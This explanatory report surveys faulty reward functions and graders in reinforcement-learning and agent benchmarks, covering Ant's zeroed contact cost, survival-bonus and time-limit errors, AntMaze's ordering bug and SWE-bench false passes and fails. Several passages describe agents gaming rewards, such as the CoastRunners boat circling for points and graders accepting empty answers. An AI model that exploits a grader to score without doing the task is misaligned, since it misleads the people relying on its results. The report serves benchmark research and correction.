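# Bugs in the Reward Functions of Reinforcement Learning and Agent Benchmarks

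## What a native reward function is and when it counts as faulty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Researchers compare agents and training methods on shared benchmarks. Older benchmarks are mostly simulated robots and video games, while newer ones give a language model tools and a task, such as repairing software or filling in a web form. Each includes code that calculates the reward for a step or checks whether the agent solved the task. This code is the benchmark's native reward function, as opposed to a reward that a user adds or a model learns.

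Some of that code is wrong, but the errors rarely cause a crash. Training runs as usual, and researchers report the final score in a table alongside others.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung et al., 2016) described the software interface that most of the field went on to use. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation (whatever the agent can see of the new situation), a reward, and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Each episode starts from a randomly drawn state. The sum of its rewards is called the return, and the agent tries to maximize the expected return.

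Many algorithms train agents to maximize the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that papers on Atari games report the undiscounted sum of rewards, so the quantity an agent trains on differs from the one in the results table.

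Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) write the reward function as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. They say this function defines the agent's task. The agent gets no other information about the task, because it has no access to the comments in the code, the name of the robot or the intentions of whoever wrote the task.

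Ant, one of the standard robot tasks, is a good example. A four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo has to move forward by applying torque at eight joints. The documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, gives this reward for version 5:

reward = survival bonus + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The survival bonus is 1 for every step in which the robot is "healthy", meaning its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres up and all the numbers in its state are finite. The forward reward is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, so if the torso moves forward 5 centimetres in one 0.05-second step, the forward reward is 1. If all eight torques are at half strength, their squares add up to 2, and the control cost, which is half that sum, is 1. The contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces. The code first clips each of the 78 force readings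 to between −1 and 1, so this cost is at most 0.039. The total reward for the step is between 0.96 and 1, about what the robot would have earned by standing still.

An Ant episode terminates if the robot becomes unhealthy, which is part of the task. If the robot is still healthy after 1,000 steps, a time limit outside the task truncates the episode. The old Gym interface did not clearly separate the two, although a learning algorithm has to treat them differently when it estimates future rewards. No rewards follow a termination, so the final state has a value of 0. After a truncation the robot could have carried on, so the algorithm should use its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car race. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, a car loses nothing by crashing just past the line. If finishing only truncates the episode,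 the best policy drives as though the race will continue.

Coding benchmarks usually give a single reward, at the end. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects, keeping 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with usable tests. The model receives the issue text and the whole codebase and must produce a patch. The success criterion is that the patch applies and every test attached to the task passes. At least one of those tests failed on the old code and passed after the human developers' fix. The rest, a median of 51 per task, check that existing functions still work.

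The grader is whatever applies the success criterion to the agent's work. In SWE-bench it is a program that runs the tests; for free-text answers, it is often another language model. SWE-bench's grader gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all count as the same failure. The developers' fix is the reference solution, a known correct answer that the grader should accept. A company that trains a model on tasks like these can give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. The grader then becomes the reward function, and its errors affect what the model learns.

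### Bugs, misspecifications and settings

People use "faulty reward" for several things that have different remedies.

A bug is code that departs from its documented intent. For example, Ant's documentation says that a healthy robot gets a survival bonus, but until the maintainers fixed it in version 5, the code gave the bonus on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy. Under the default settings, the first unhealthy step also ends the episode, so the error added only one point per fall. We can call this a bug without deciding what good walking is, because the code did not match the documentation.

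A reward function is misspecified when its code follows the documented rule but the rule misses the real goal. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race. The score counter worked correctly, but OpenAI's researchers had wrongly assumed that the score would track finishing the race. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such cases by how the written reward differs from the true one. The written reward can give the right considerations the wrong weights, use the wrong measurements for a concept, or measure over too narrow a domain.

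Evaluation settings are a separate issue, because two correct papers can use different settings and report different results. Some Atari games give the player several lives. By default, the Gymnasium and Dopamine libraries continue the episode after a lost life, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. Castro trained the same algorithm both ways and found large differences in performance. Neither default is a mistake, but results from the two are not directly comparable. Language-model evaluation has the same problem. *SafetyRepro* (2026) produced all six possible orderings of three models on the alignment benchmark XSTest by changing only the evaluation settings.

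This report mainly covers bugs, but it includes misspecifications and settings when they can't be distinguished from bugs. That happens more often than the definitions suggest, partly because documentation is often so thin that "documented intent" has to be guessed from a variable name, and partly because a reward function depends on the software around it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a flaw in the simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They count this as a misspecified task, since the designer had wrongly assumed sound physics. The simulator's maintainer would call it a bug, and both descriptions seem fair.

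The distinction between a bug and a misspecification is even less clear in coding tests. A test suite that accepts a wrong patch may contain a mistyped check or lack a check that nobody thought of, and the agent's score is the same either way. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) therefore sets aside the cause and uses the term "outcome validity" for evaluations in which a positive result from the grader coincides with success at the task. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, which an agent can do through either a bug or a misspecification.

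A faulty reward function can be harmless when a benchmark is used only to compare learning algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when Atari games serve this purpose, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, because the test is how well the algorithm pursues the objective it has. The comparison is fair if every algorithm trains on the same objective, even an odd one. The fault does matter if the objective differed between algorithms, or if readers take the score as evidence that a robot can walk or that a model can repair software.

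### Gym's promise about version numbers

Reinforcement learning usually has no hidden test set. The environment on which an agent trains also produces its reported score, so two scores are comparable only if both came from the same environment code. To avoid comparisons between results from before and after a change, Brockman and colleagues adopted what they called strict versioning. They guaranteed that any change to an environment would raise its version number, so if the pole-balancing task CartPole-v0 ever changed in function, they would rename it CartPole-v1.

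Researchers often copy a rival method's score from an older paper instead of running the method again. In doing so, they assume that a name such as Ant-v4 always refers to the same reward function. If a bonus or penalty changes but the name doesn't, the difference between the two scores reflects both the method and the reward change, and readers cannot separate the two effects. Even tiny amounts per step can add up. Ant-v4 leaves out the contact cost by default, while Ant-v5 always subtracts it. At 0.02 a step, this lowers the score for identical movements by 20 points over a full episode. Readers can at least see from the version suffix that the two scores belong to different tasks.

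The versioning rule matters even more for bug fixes, because a fix also changes the environment. If maintainers correct a reward in place, new results are no longer comparable with earlier ones, and readers aren't told. Leaving the bug alone keeps scores comparable but wrong. Releasing the fix under a new version number avoids this choice. Eight years after the original guarantee, Towers and colleagues describe the rule only as a convention. The same Ant environment name has also covered different rewards when an underlying library changed.

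### False passes, false fails and the measured success rate

When a benchmark grades results as pass or fail, the grader can accept a wrong result (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). For example, a test produces a false fail if it rejects a working patch because the fix isn't written in one particular way. False fails can be common. In 2026 OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that it had created to weed out impossible tasks. The audit covered 27.6% of the dataset, chosen from problems that models often failed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up at least 16% of the whole dataset.

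Let p be an agent's true success rate, n the false-fail rate (the share of its right results that the grader rejects) and f the false-pass rate (the share of its wrong results that the grader accepts). The measured success rate is

m = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts correct results that the grader accepts, and the second counts wrong results that it accepts. An agent that never succeeds therefore scores f, and one that always succeeds scores 1 − n. This means that running a do-nothing agent estimates f and running a reference solution estimates n, though each estimate covers only the kind of output that agent or solution produces.

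Errors of this sort can put two agents in the wrong order:

| | True rate p | False-fail rate n | False-pass rate f | Measured rate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

A solves ten percentage points more of the tasks than B but scores four points lower. Any false-pass rate above 0.22 would have put B ahead.

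The reversal depends on the grader having different error rates for the two agents. Rearranging the formula gives m = f + p(1 − n − f). If A and B shared the same n and f, the measured gap between them would be the true gap multiplied by 1 − n − f, so it would keep its sign as long as n and f add up to less than 1. With f at 0.30 for both, A would measure 0.66 and B 0.60. The same grader can have a different f for each agent because f is a share of that agent's own wrong results, and agents go wrong in different ways. If a grader accepts empty answers, for example, an agent that submits nothing when it is stuck passes every time, while an agent that submits a wrong attempt fails.

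*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) derives the same formula for language-model graders and the direction of the error. The measured rate is too high when p is below f/(f + n) and too low when p is above it. This threshold is 0.75 for agent B, so its true rate of 0.50 is overestimated. For agent A the threshold is 0.33, so its true rate of 0.60 is underestimated.

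*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports real data in which LLM graders reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the biology questions of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. By the answer key, Gemma 3 scored higher, 0.766 to 0.718. A third model, Mistral Large, then graded the reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and its raw verdicts scored Gemma 3 lower than Qwen by 0.127. A different grader, Gemma 4 31B, scored it lower by 0.115. The reversal came mostly from false fails. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's right answers and about 1% of Qwen's, while it accepted 60 to 65% of each model's wrong answers. Hiding the answer letter presumably made the grading harder than usual, so error rates this high may not be typical.

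Anyone who knows n and f can solve the formula for p: p = (m − f)/(1 − n − f). Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and Lee and colleagues recommend it. Applied to the table, it recovers 0.60 and 0.50. However, someone has to estimate the error rates from hand-checked results. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 of these to get an uncertainty interval narrower than 0.1, even with an unlimited test set. The rates also have to belong to the agent in question. Correcting B's score with A's rates gives 0.65, which is further from the truth than the raw 0.60. Fiedler found the same problem on the biology questions, where reusing Qwen's error rates for Gemma 3 widened the false gap from 0.127 to 0.330.

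## Missing and miscalculated reward terms in simulated robot tasks

The reward in a simulated robot task is a sum of several terms that the code computes at every step, and one term can be wrong for years while the total still looks reasonable. This happened to the contact cost in Ant and in Humanoid, a two-legged robot task from the same collection.

### One step of a running Ant

With the default weights, a healthy Ant's reward for a step is

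reward = 1 + v − 0.5 × (a₁² + … + a₈²) − 0.0005 × (f₁² + … + f₇₈²)

Here v is the torso's forward speed, the a's are the eight torques and the f's are the clipped contact-force readings.

Suppose the robot's torso moves 30 centimetres in one 0.05-second step, so v is 6. All eight torques are at half strength, which makes the control cost 1. If 30 of the force readings are at their limit, the contact cost is 0.0005 × 30 = 0.015. The reward is then 1 + 6 − 1 − 0.015 = 5.985, and a thousand such steps return 5,985. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* lists Ant's reward threshold, the return at which the task counts as solved, as 6,000.

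Each body part has six force readings, three for forces and three for torques. Ant has 13 parts, which gives 78 readings. Versions 2 and 3 also included six readings for the "world body", the fixed background of the simulation, and these are always zero. All 84 values were among the 111 numbers in the agent's observation, so a fault in the readings would affect both the reward and the observation.

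### How the contact forces went to zero

The Gym user pratikac (2019) reported such a fault on GitHub in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. A short script took random actions and printed the size of the last 84 observation values. The size was always zero, although the robot was touching the ground.

Another user in the thread, AlexanderGri, traced the zeros to MuJoCo 2.0. Earlier versions of the simulator ran a function called mj_rnePostConstraint by default, which filled in the array of external forces. MuJoCo 2.0 runs it only if the robot model contains a force sensor that needs the result. The array still had the right size, but it now held zeros. Gym's code clipped and squared these zeros and subtracted a contact cost of zero, without raising an error. Humanoid read its forces from the same array, so its contact cost was also zero. A one-line test that the cost is sometimes above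 zero would have caught the bug.

The environment names did not change, despite Gym's versioning rule, because the new behaviour came from a library that the environments depended on. Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 now each had one reward function with MuJoCo 1.5 and another with MuJoCo 2.0. Someone reading a paper that used Ant-v2 could not tell which reward function it was unless the researchers also reported the MuJoCo version.

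AlexanderGri suggested two repairs that would have kept MuJoCo 2.0, either adding force sensors to the robot models or calling the skipped function directly. The Gym maintainer Christopher Hesse preferred to stay on the older version, though AlexanderGri objected that some researchers needed 2.0 to simulate deformable objects. In November 2019 Hesse announced that the installation requirements for Gym's robot tasks would exclude MuJoCo 2.0, saying that the tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway". Users could override the requirement, and if they did, the tasks still ran and still returned zeros.

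After Hesse's decision, the user DanielTakeshi asked whether anyone could still trust papers that had used the new simulator. Another user, tarod13, replied that comparing their scores with older ones was pointless, but that comparing methods under the same simulator was as valid as before. That seems right for the reward, because if every method in a paper trained without a contact cost, its absence gave none of them an advantage. The paper may still describe the task wrongly.

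A maintainer closed a separate report, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, in favour of an older discussion about zeros in the observations. The user anyboby objected that contact forces were part of the reward function and should stay the same across supported simulator versions. The thread also contains workaround code that, in one user's check, gave the same rewards as MuJoCo 1.50 from equal states.

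The fault was still there in February 2022. JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that all 84 contact force values stayed at zero over 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1.0. JamesKCS argued that the earlier reports should not have been closed, because the installation instructions by then told users to install version 2.1. JamesKCS also believed that users had to buy a licence for the older simulator, but another user, ikostrikov, pointed out that the licence was now free and suggested trying MuJoCo 1.5, which restored the forces.

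### The experiment behind version 4

Later in 2022, version 4 of the robot tasks moved to a new Python interface for MuJoCo. The maintainers also made Ant's contact forces work again, but left them off by default. Turning on the use_contact_forces switch both added the 84 readings to the observation and subtracted the contact cost from the reward.

The maintainers had based the default on an experiment in which agents seemed to do worse with contact forces than without them. Andreas Kallinteris, a Gymnasium contributor, noticed that the two arms of the experiment had used different reward functions. Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces the exchange. The contact cost was subtracted from the agent's reward only in the arm where the agent observed the forces. A robot in that arm would have scored lower than one in the other arm with exactly the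 same gait.

A lower learning curve in the first arm could therefore have had three causes. The extra inputs might have made learning harder, the penalty might have changed what the agent learned, or the penalty might only have lowered the score for equally good running. To isolate the effect of the inputs, the maintainers would have had to give both arms the same reward and vary only the observation.

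The maintainer Rodrigo de Lazcano agreed on 15 December 2022, writing that they had overlooked how the contact cost affected the return, that the team's original justification was wrong, and that he would run the suggested experiments. He still saw no need for a version 5, partly because agents had learned successfully without the forces. Another maintainer proposed adding a note to the documentation instead. The note would have warned careful readers, but Ant-v4's default reward would still have differed from that of Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 on the old simulator. The existing documentation was not much help either, because Gym described Ant-v4 as no longer having the contact-force issue. The forces worked again, but a user who accepted the defaults got no contact cost.

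The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date version 5 to October 2024, five years after pratikac's report. Version 5 separates two choices that version 4 had tied together. According to the foundation's version history for Ant, the reward now always includes the contact cost, though users can remove its effect by setting its weight to zero. A separate option controls whether the agent observes the contact forces. The maintainers also removed the world body's six constant zeros from the observation.

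| Ant version | Simulator or setting | Numbers in the observation | Contact cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 and v3 | MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111, including 84 force values | Subtracted |
| v2 and v3 | MuJoCo 2.0 and later | 111, of which 84 are always zero | Always zero |
| v4 | Default | 27, no force values | Left out |
| v4 | Contact forces switched on | 111, including 84 force values | Subtracted |
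| v5 | Default | 105, including 78 force values | Subtracted |

Humanoid had no such switch. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* notes a bug in version 4 that made the contact cost always zero, but the version history on the same page lists the cost as "removed in v4" and restored in version 5. An accidental zero and a deliberate removal produce the same reward, and the maintainers' description does not settle which one this was.

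### How much the missing penalty could change a score

For Ant, the direct effect is small. At its maximum of 0.039 per step, the contact cost would subtract 39 points over 1,000 steps, or 0.65% of the 6,000-point threshold.

The usual effect is probably smaller still. When JamesKCS ran a million random steps on MuJoCo 1.5 and printed the range of each value, only 54 of the 84 were ever nonzero. The first segment of each leg never registered a force. With 54 active readings, the largest possible penalty is 0.027 a step, or 27 an episode. A trained robot moves differently from one that takes random actions, so 27 is an estimate rather than a hard limit like 39.

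Both figures are for a robot that makes the same movements with and without the penalty. Any larger effect must come from a change in what the agent learns, which could happen in two ways.

The penalty is badly designed for teaching the robot to walk more gently. The Farama Foundation describes it as a penalty for contact forces that are too large, but the clipping limit is very low for this robot. Ant has a mass of 911 grams, so it weighs about 9 newtons. When it stands still on four feet, each foot carries a little over 2 newtons, which is already above the limit of 1. A gentle step and a hard landing can therefore produce the same clipped vertical reading. The penalty depends more on how many readings are active than on how hard the robot hits the ground, so losing it probably removed little guidance.

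The lost observations could matter more, since without them the agent has no direct sense of touch. In pratikac's thread, tarod13 guessed that this made the task harder. The design of the version 4 experiment could not support the opposite conclusion, although its results seemed to favor it. The remaining evidence is de Lazcano's observation that agents can learn Ant without the forces, which doesn't show whether they learn it faster or end up with a better gait.

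The bound for Ant does not apply to Humanoid, because Humanoid's code does not clip each force reading. It sums the squares of the raw forces and multiplies the result by 0.0000005. A single reading of about 1,400 would be enough for a penalty of 1 on that step, against a survival bonus of 5. The documentation mentions a cap of 10 but is inconsistent about where it applies. In the formula, the cap limits the sum of squares before the multiplication, so the penalty could never exceed 0.000005 per step. In the table of arguments, it limits the final penalty, which could then reach 10. The table's version is more plausible, because the formula's would make the term pointless. If the table is correct, the missing penalty could in principle have been twice the survival bonus on a single step.

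The maintainers measured some of these effects. The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 links to GitHub discussions of the impact of restoring Humanoid's contact cost, but does not summarise the results. It does report that removing inputs that were always zero from Ant, Humanoid and a related task made training 5 to 7% faster with one common algorithm. That figure does not measure the effect of the missing contact cost.

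### The survival bonus on the step of a fall

Version 5 also fixed an error that gave unhealthy robots a survival bonus. The source code shows what caused the error and why it added only one bonus per fall.

*Mujoco* (2020), a blog post, reproduces Gym's code for version 3 of Hopper, a one-legged robot with the same kind of bonus. The code pays the bonus if the robot is healthy *or* if the setting that ends an episode after a fall is switched on, so the bonus works as documented only when that setting is off. When it is on, the robot gets the bonus even on an unhealthy step, but the episode ends on that step, so the robot cannot keep collecting the bonus after a fall. In Humanoid, which has a larger bonus than Ant, a fall earned an undeserved 5 points.

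The odd condition may have been an attempt to keep scores comparable. The post also contains older code for Walker2d, a two-legged robot confined to a vertical plane. That code adds the bonus unconditionally on every step, then ends the episode if the robot has fallen. A programmer making termination optional could have added the "or" to keep the default rewards exactly as they were.

The Farama Foundation reports that the correction led to faster learning, even though one point per fall hardly changes a return in the thousands. The correction may have helped by increasing the difference in value between staying upright and falling. Ignoring the other reward terms, let V be the agent's estimate of the discounted rewards still to come if it stays upright. Under the old code, a step that ended in a fall earned 1 and a step that kept the robot upright was worth 1 + γV, a difference of γV. Under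 the new code, the fall earns 0, so the difference is 1 + γV.

At the start of training, V is often close to zero, so under the old code the agent got almost no immediate signal that falling was worse than standing. It had to learn this indirectly, as its estimates of future rewards improved. The correction matters much less later, because with γ at 0.99 the bonus alone can bring V to 100, and the extra point then raises the difference between standing and falling only from 99 to 100. This fits the reported speed-up, though the announcement gives no figure for it.

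*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, from the reinforcement learning library MushroomRL, gets this condition wrong in a different way. It gives the Ant robot the bonus only if the robot is healthy and termination is on. This produces the right reward under the default settings, but a healthy robot gets no bonus if a user turns termination off.

### Wrong labels and late positions

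Some of the faults that version 5 fixed were in the logs, not in the reward itself. At each step, the environment returns a dictionary of extra information that includes the separate reward terms. In Ant, the control-cost entry sometimes contained the contact cost instead. In another environment in the collection, the control-cost entry left out the weight that the reward function applied.

An agent trains on the total reward, so these errors did not affect ordinary training, but they could mislead a researcher trying to understand it. In the running Ant example, the control cost is 1, while the contact cost can never exceed 0.039. A log that recorded the contact cost in place of the control cost would make the robot's effort look at least 25 times smaller than it was. The error could also affect training if someone rebuilt the reward from the logged terms, for example to try different weights.

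A subtler problem was that the logged positions were one simulator step behind. MuJoCo stores a robot's position both as joint coordinates, which the simulator updates directly, and as the location of each body part in space, which it derives from the joint coordinates. The logs used the derived locations, which lagged by one step. In Ant, a simulator step lasts 0.01 seconds and the agent acts once every five steps. At 6 metres per second, the logged position would be 6 centimetres behind the robot's current one.

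A researcher who calculated forward speed from these logs would barely notice the lag, because the speed for each step depends on the difference between two positions that are both late by the same amount. Over a whole episode the differences add up to the total distance covered, so the only loss is the movement in the last 0.01 seconds. At 6 metres per second, that loss would be 0.06 ÷ 0.05 = 1.2 points. The lag is more of a problem for anyone who combines the logged position with other measurements from the same step, because the position and the other measurements describe slightly different moments.

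### A maze reward calculated after the goal had moved

The contact cost was a minor term, so most of the reward remained without it, but an ordering error in AntMaze removed the entire reward. AntMaze, a task in Gymnasium's companion library Gymnasium-Robotics, puts the four-legged robot in a maze and rewards it for reaching a goal.

When the continuing_task option is on, the episode does not end when the robot reaches the goal. The environment moves the goal, and the robot continues towards it. The code should therefore check whether the robot has reached the goal and calculate the reward before moving the goal. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for the library explain that the code moved the goal first. The reward calculation then compared the robot's position with the new goal, which the robot had not reached, and returned zero, so an agent that found every goal in the maze got the same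 return as one that did nothing.

The agent could learn nothing about the maze from this reward, but the fault was not obvious from a learning curve. When a task gives a reward only at the goal, an untrained agent may receive zero reward for a long time, so a researcher who saw a flat line at zero could reasonably have blamed the algorithm or the difficulty of the maze. To tell a broken reward from a hard task, someone had to place the robot at the goal, or watch it arrive, and check the reward.

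The maintainers fixed the order in September 2023 and released the corrected reward as AntMaze-v4. That version also fixed the check that the robot's starting position was far enough from the goal. The check had left out the factor that scales the maze to its full size, so the robot could start an episode in a state that already counted as finished.

### Faults in the robot model

Some mistakes in these tasks are outside the reward function. Walker2d's robot had a friction of 0.9 on its right foot and 1.9 on its left. A comment in the model file reproduced in *Mujoco* shows that someone made the left leg by copying the right one and renaming the parts. Version 5 sets both feet to 1.9.

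The uneven feet changed how the robot moved when the agent applied a given torque, but the reward still measured forward speed correctly. A robot that learned to limp quickly had covered the distance it was rewarded for, and no agent could have earned a point that the documented reward rule did not allow. In the notation of Towers and colleagues, the fault was in the transition function T, which produces the next state, and not in the reward function R.

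Fixing a fault in the robot model, like fixing one in the reward, makes scores from before and after the fix incomparable. Gym 0.21.0 changed Humanoid's model slightly but kept the names Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3, and the Farama Foundation now warns against comparing training results across that release.

A later simulator update, MuJoCo 3, again changed how an existing environment behaved. In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a target, and the object in the version 4 model was far too light, which became a problem with the new simulator. The maintainers corrected the model in version 5 and blocked version 4 from running on MuJoCo 3. Users who try that combination get an error message, unlike Ant's users in 2019.

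## Episode endings and the bonus for staying upright

Ant's reward formula has no penalty for falling, but a fall can reduce the robot's total reward more than anything else it does, because the episode ends and the robot gets no more reward. The rule for ending an episode is therefore part of the reward, even if it is in a separate function. Towers and colleagues describe termination as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero.

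### What a fall costs

A bonus of 1 on every step is worth 100 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The 1,000-step time limit hardly matters, since the first 1,000 terms add up to 99.996. A robot that falls loses nearly all of this. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no time limit, it would lose about 1,000. The implicit penalty for falling therefore depends on the discount factor, a setting of the learning algorithm that the benchmark doesn't control.

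Results tables for these robots usually give the undiscounted return. An Ant that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000, a sixth of the 6,000-point threshold, so a score of 1,000 is no evidence that the robot can walk.

Discounting also changes which behaviour looks better. Suppose one Ant stands still for the whole episode, while another runs from the start, earning 5.985 a step as in the earlier example, and then falls. The runner has to last 168 steps to beat the standing Ant in the results table, but only 19 to beat it in discounted value, because most of the bonuses it loses by falling are far in the future. An agent can therefore learn to run recklessly and score worse than a motionless one, even when the code has no errors.

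The survival bonus makes staying upright worthwhile before the robot can walk. If an untrained Ant picks each of its eight torques uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the average square of a torque is 1/3, so the average control cost is 0.5 × 8/3 = 1.33 a step. Without a bonus or forward progress, this robot would do better by falling at once, which ends the episode. The bonus of 1 a step reduces its average loss to 0.33, and gentler movements then make its reward positive.

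The size of the bonus matters too. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained Walker2D in the PyBullet simulator with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They ran each setting ten times and left the bonus out of the test scores. The default of 1 did far better than the others. With no bonus, the robot learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step. At 5 a step, standing still is worth 500 in discounted value, so the robot risks a lot by trying to walk.

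### The target that the algorithm learns from

Many algorithms learn a function Q, which estimates the discounted return from taking a given action in a given state. That return is the reward for the current step plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. If the step terminates the episode, the second part is zero. After each step, the algorithm therefore moves its estimate towards the target

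y = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × Q(next state)

where "terminated" is 1 if the task ended on this step and 0 if it did not, and Q(next state) is the estimate for the action that the agent would take there. Using an estimate in place of rewards that the agent has not yet collected is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the time limit cuts off an Ant that has stood for 1,000 steps. The correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program records the time limit as a termination, the target is 1. In version 4, which still gave a robot the bonus on the step when it fell, a standing robot that fell over would also have had a target of 1.

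The agent usually has no clock in its observations, so a standing posture looks the same on step 10 as on step 1,000. Most of the time the algorithm gets a high target for this posture, but once per episode it gets a target of 1, and it settles on an average. If the agent always stands still and the algorithm learns equally from every step, the limit appears to end the episode with probability 1/T on any step, where T is the limit. The learned value V then satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V, which gives these results:

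| Time limit | Learned value at γ = 0.99 | Learned value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Handled correctly | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 steps, recorded as a termination | 91 | 500 |
| 300 steps, recorded as a termination | 75 | 231 |
| 50 steps, recorded as a termination | 34 | 48 |

The error is modest with the usual settings for these robots, a limit of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. It becomes serious with shorter episodes or a discount factor closer to 1. It also grows as the agent improves, because a robot that always falls within 100 steps never reaches the limit, while one that stays upright longer can.

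The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real fall. The algorithm then adds an estimate of the fallen state's value, although it has never trained on a step that starts there. That estimate can be almost anything, and if it is high, falling appears to carry no penalty.

### Experiments with time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the algorithm should count no reward after it, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit exists only to give the agent more varied starting points in training, the algorithm should bootstrap when time runs out.

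For the first situation, they trained the algorithm PPO on 19 of Gym's robot tasks with ten random seeds, with and without the remaining time in the observation. Including the remaining time improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. On tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, standard PPO often did as well at first but then stopped improving, as one would expect if the problem starts when robots survive long enough to reach the time limit. Without discounting, standard PPO often became unstable, and in one case Hopper learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus.

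The time limit also led Hopper to throw itself forward just before the end of 300-step episodes, gaining some distance when a fall could no longer reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". It is the right solution to a 300-step task, but a poor one if the researcher wanted a robot that keeps hopping.

For that purpose, they tested bootstrapping at the time limit. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures) then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Bootstrapping also gave much better results on a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, with training episodes of 50 steps and tests of 1,000. Both tests run far beyond the training limit, where bootstrapping should help most, so they don't show how much it would add to an ordinary 1,000-step score.

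Another of their experiments shows how this error can mislead researchers about a different part of the algorithm. Zhang and Sutton had reported that agents learn worse when they store too many past steps for reuse. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small grid world, averaging over 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, learning was much faster and the number of stored steps made almost no difference, so most of the apparent harm in that grid world came from the handling of time limits.

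Reda and colleagues found a similar benefit with another algorithm, TD3, on the PyBullet robots. Over ten runs per setting, bootstrapping at the time limit helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the limit more often. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so every episode runs to the limit. They add that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same algorithm on the same environment version because only one of them bootstraps at the limit when computing the learning target.

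### From one flag to two

The old Gym interface made the mistake easy because its single flag, "done", covered both kinds of ending. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives an example of the resulting incorrect code, which multiplies the next state's value by (1 − done) and so removes future rewards after a truncation too. Gym reported truncations separately in the dictionary of extra information, but programmers had to know to look there.

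The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* state that "a majority of deep reinforcement learning algorithm implementations are incorrect" because "done" does not mean termination. The notes give no count, so this is the maintainers' judgement. Version 0.25 introduced separate values for termination and truncation, and the foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the change took effect in Gym 0.26 and every version of Gymnasium.

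The step function now returns five values instead of four, so old programs stop with an error until someone updates them. The quickest update is to set `done = terminated or truncated`. That is fine for deciding when to start a new episode, but also using this flag in the learning target brings back the old mistake.

Even with the right flag, an algorithm can bootstrap from the wrong state. Programs that run many copies of an environment at once often reset each copy automatically when its episode ends. The returned observation may then be the first of the next episode, with the final observation of the old episode stored in the extra information. An algorithm that misses this uses the value of the new episode's first state instead of the value of the state where time ran out. The foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* reports that the release returns the final observation directly. *Jaxnasium* (2026)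 keeps it in the extra information, and describes a related library, Gymnax, as having separate flags only from its own version 1.0.

The native reward function is correct in all these cases, because every reward matches the documentation. The error is in how the learning algorithm handles the end of the episode. A false game-over signal from an Atari game would also cut off future rewards, but that error is in the environment itself, and having two flags doesn't fix it.

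### Learned rewards that favour surviving or quitting

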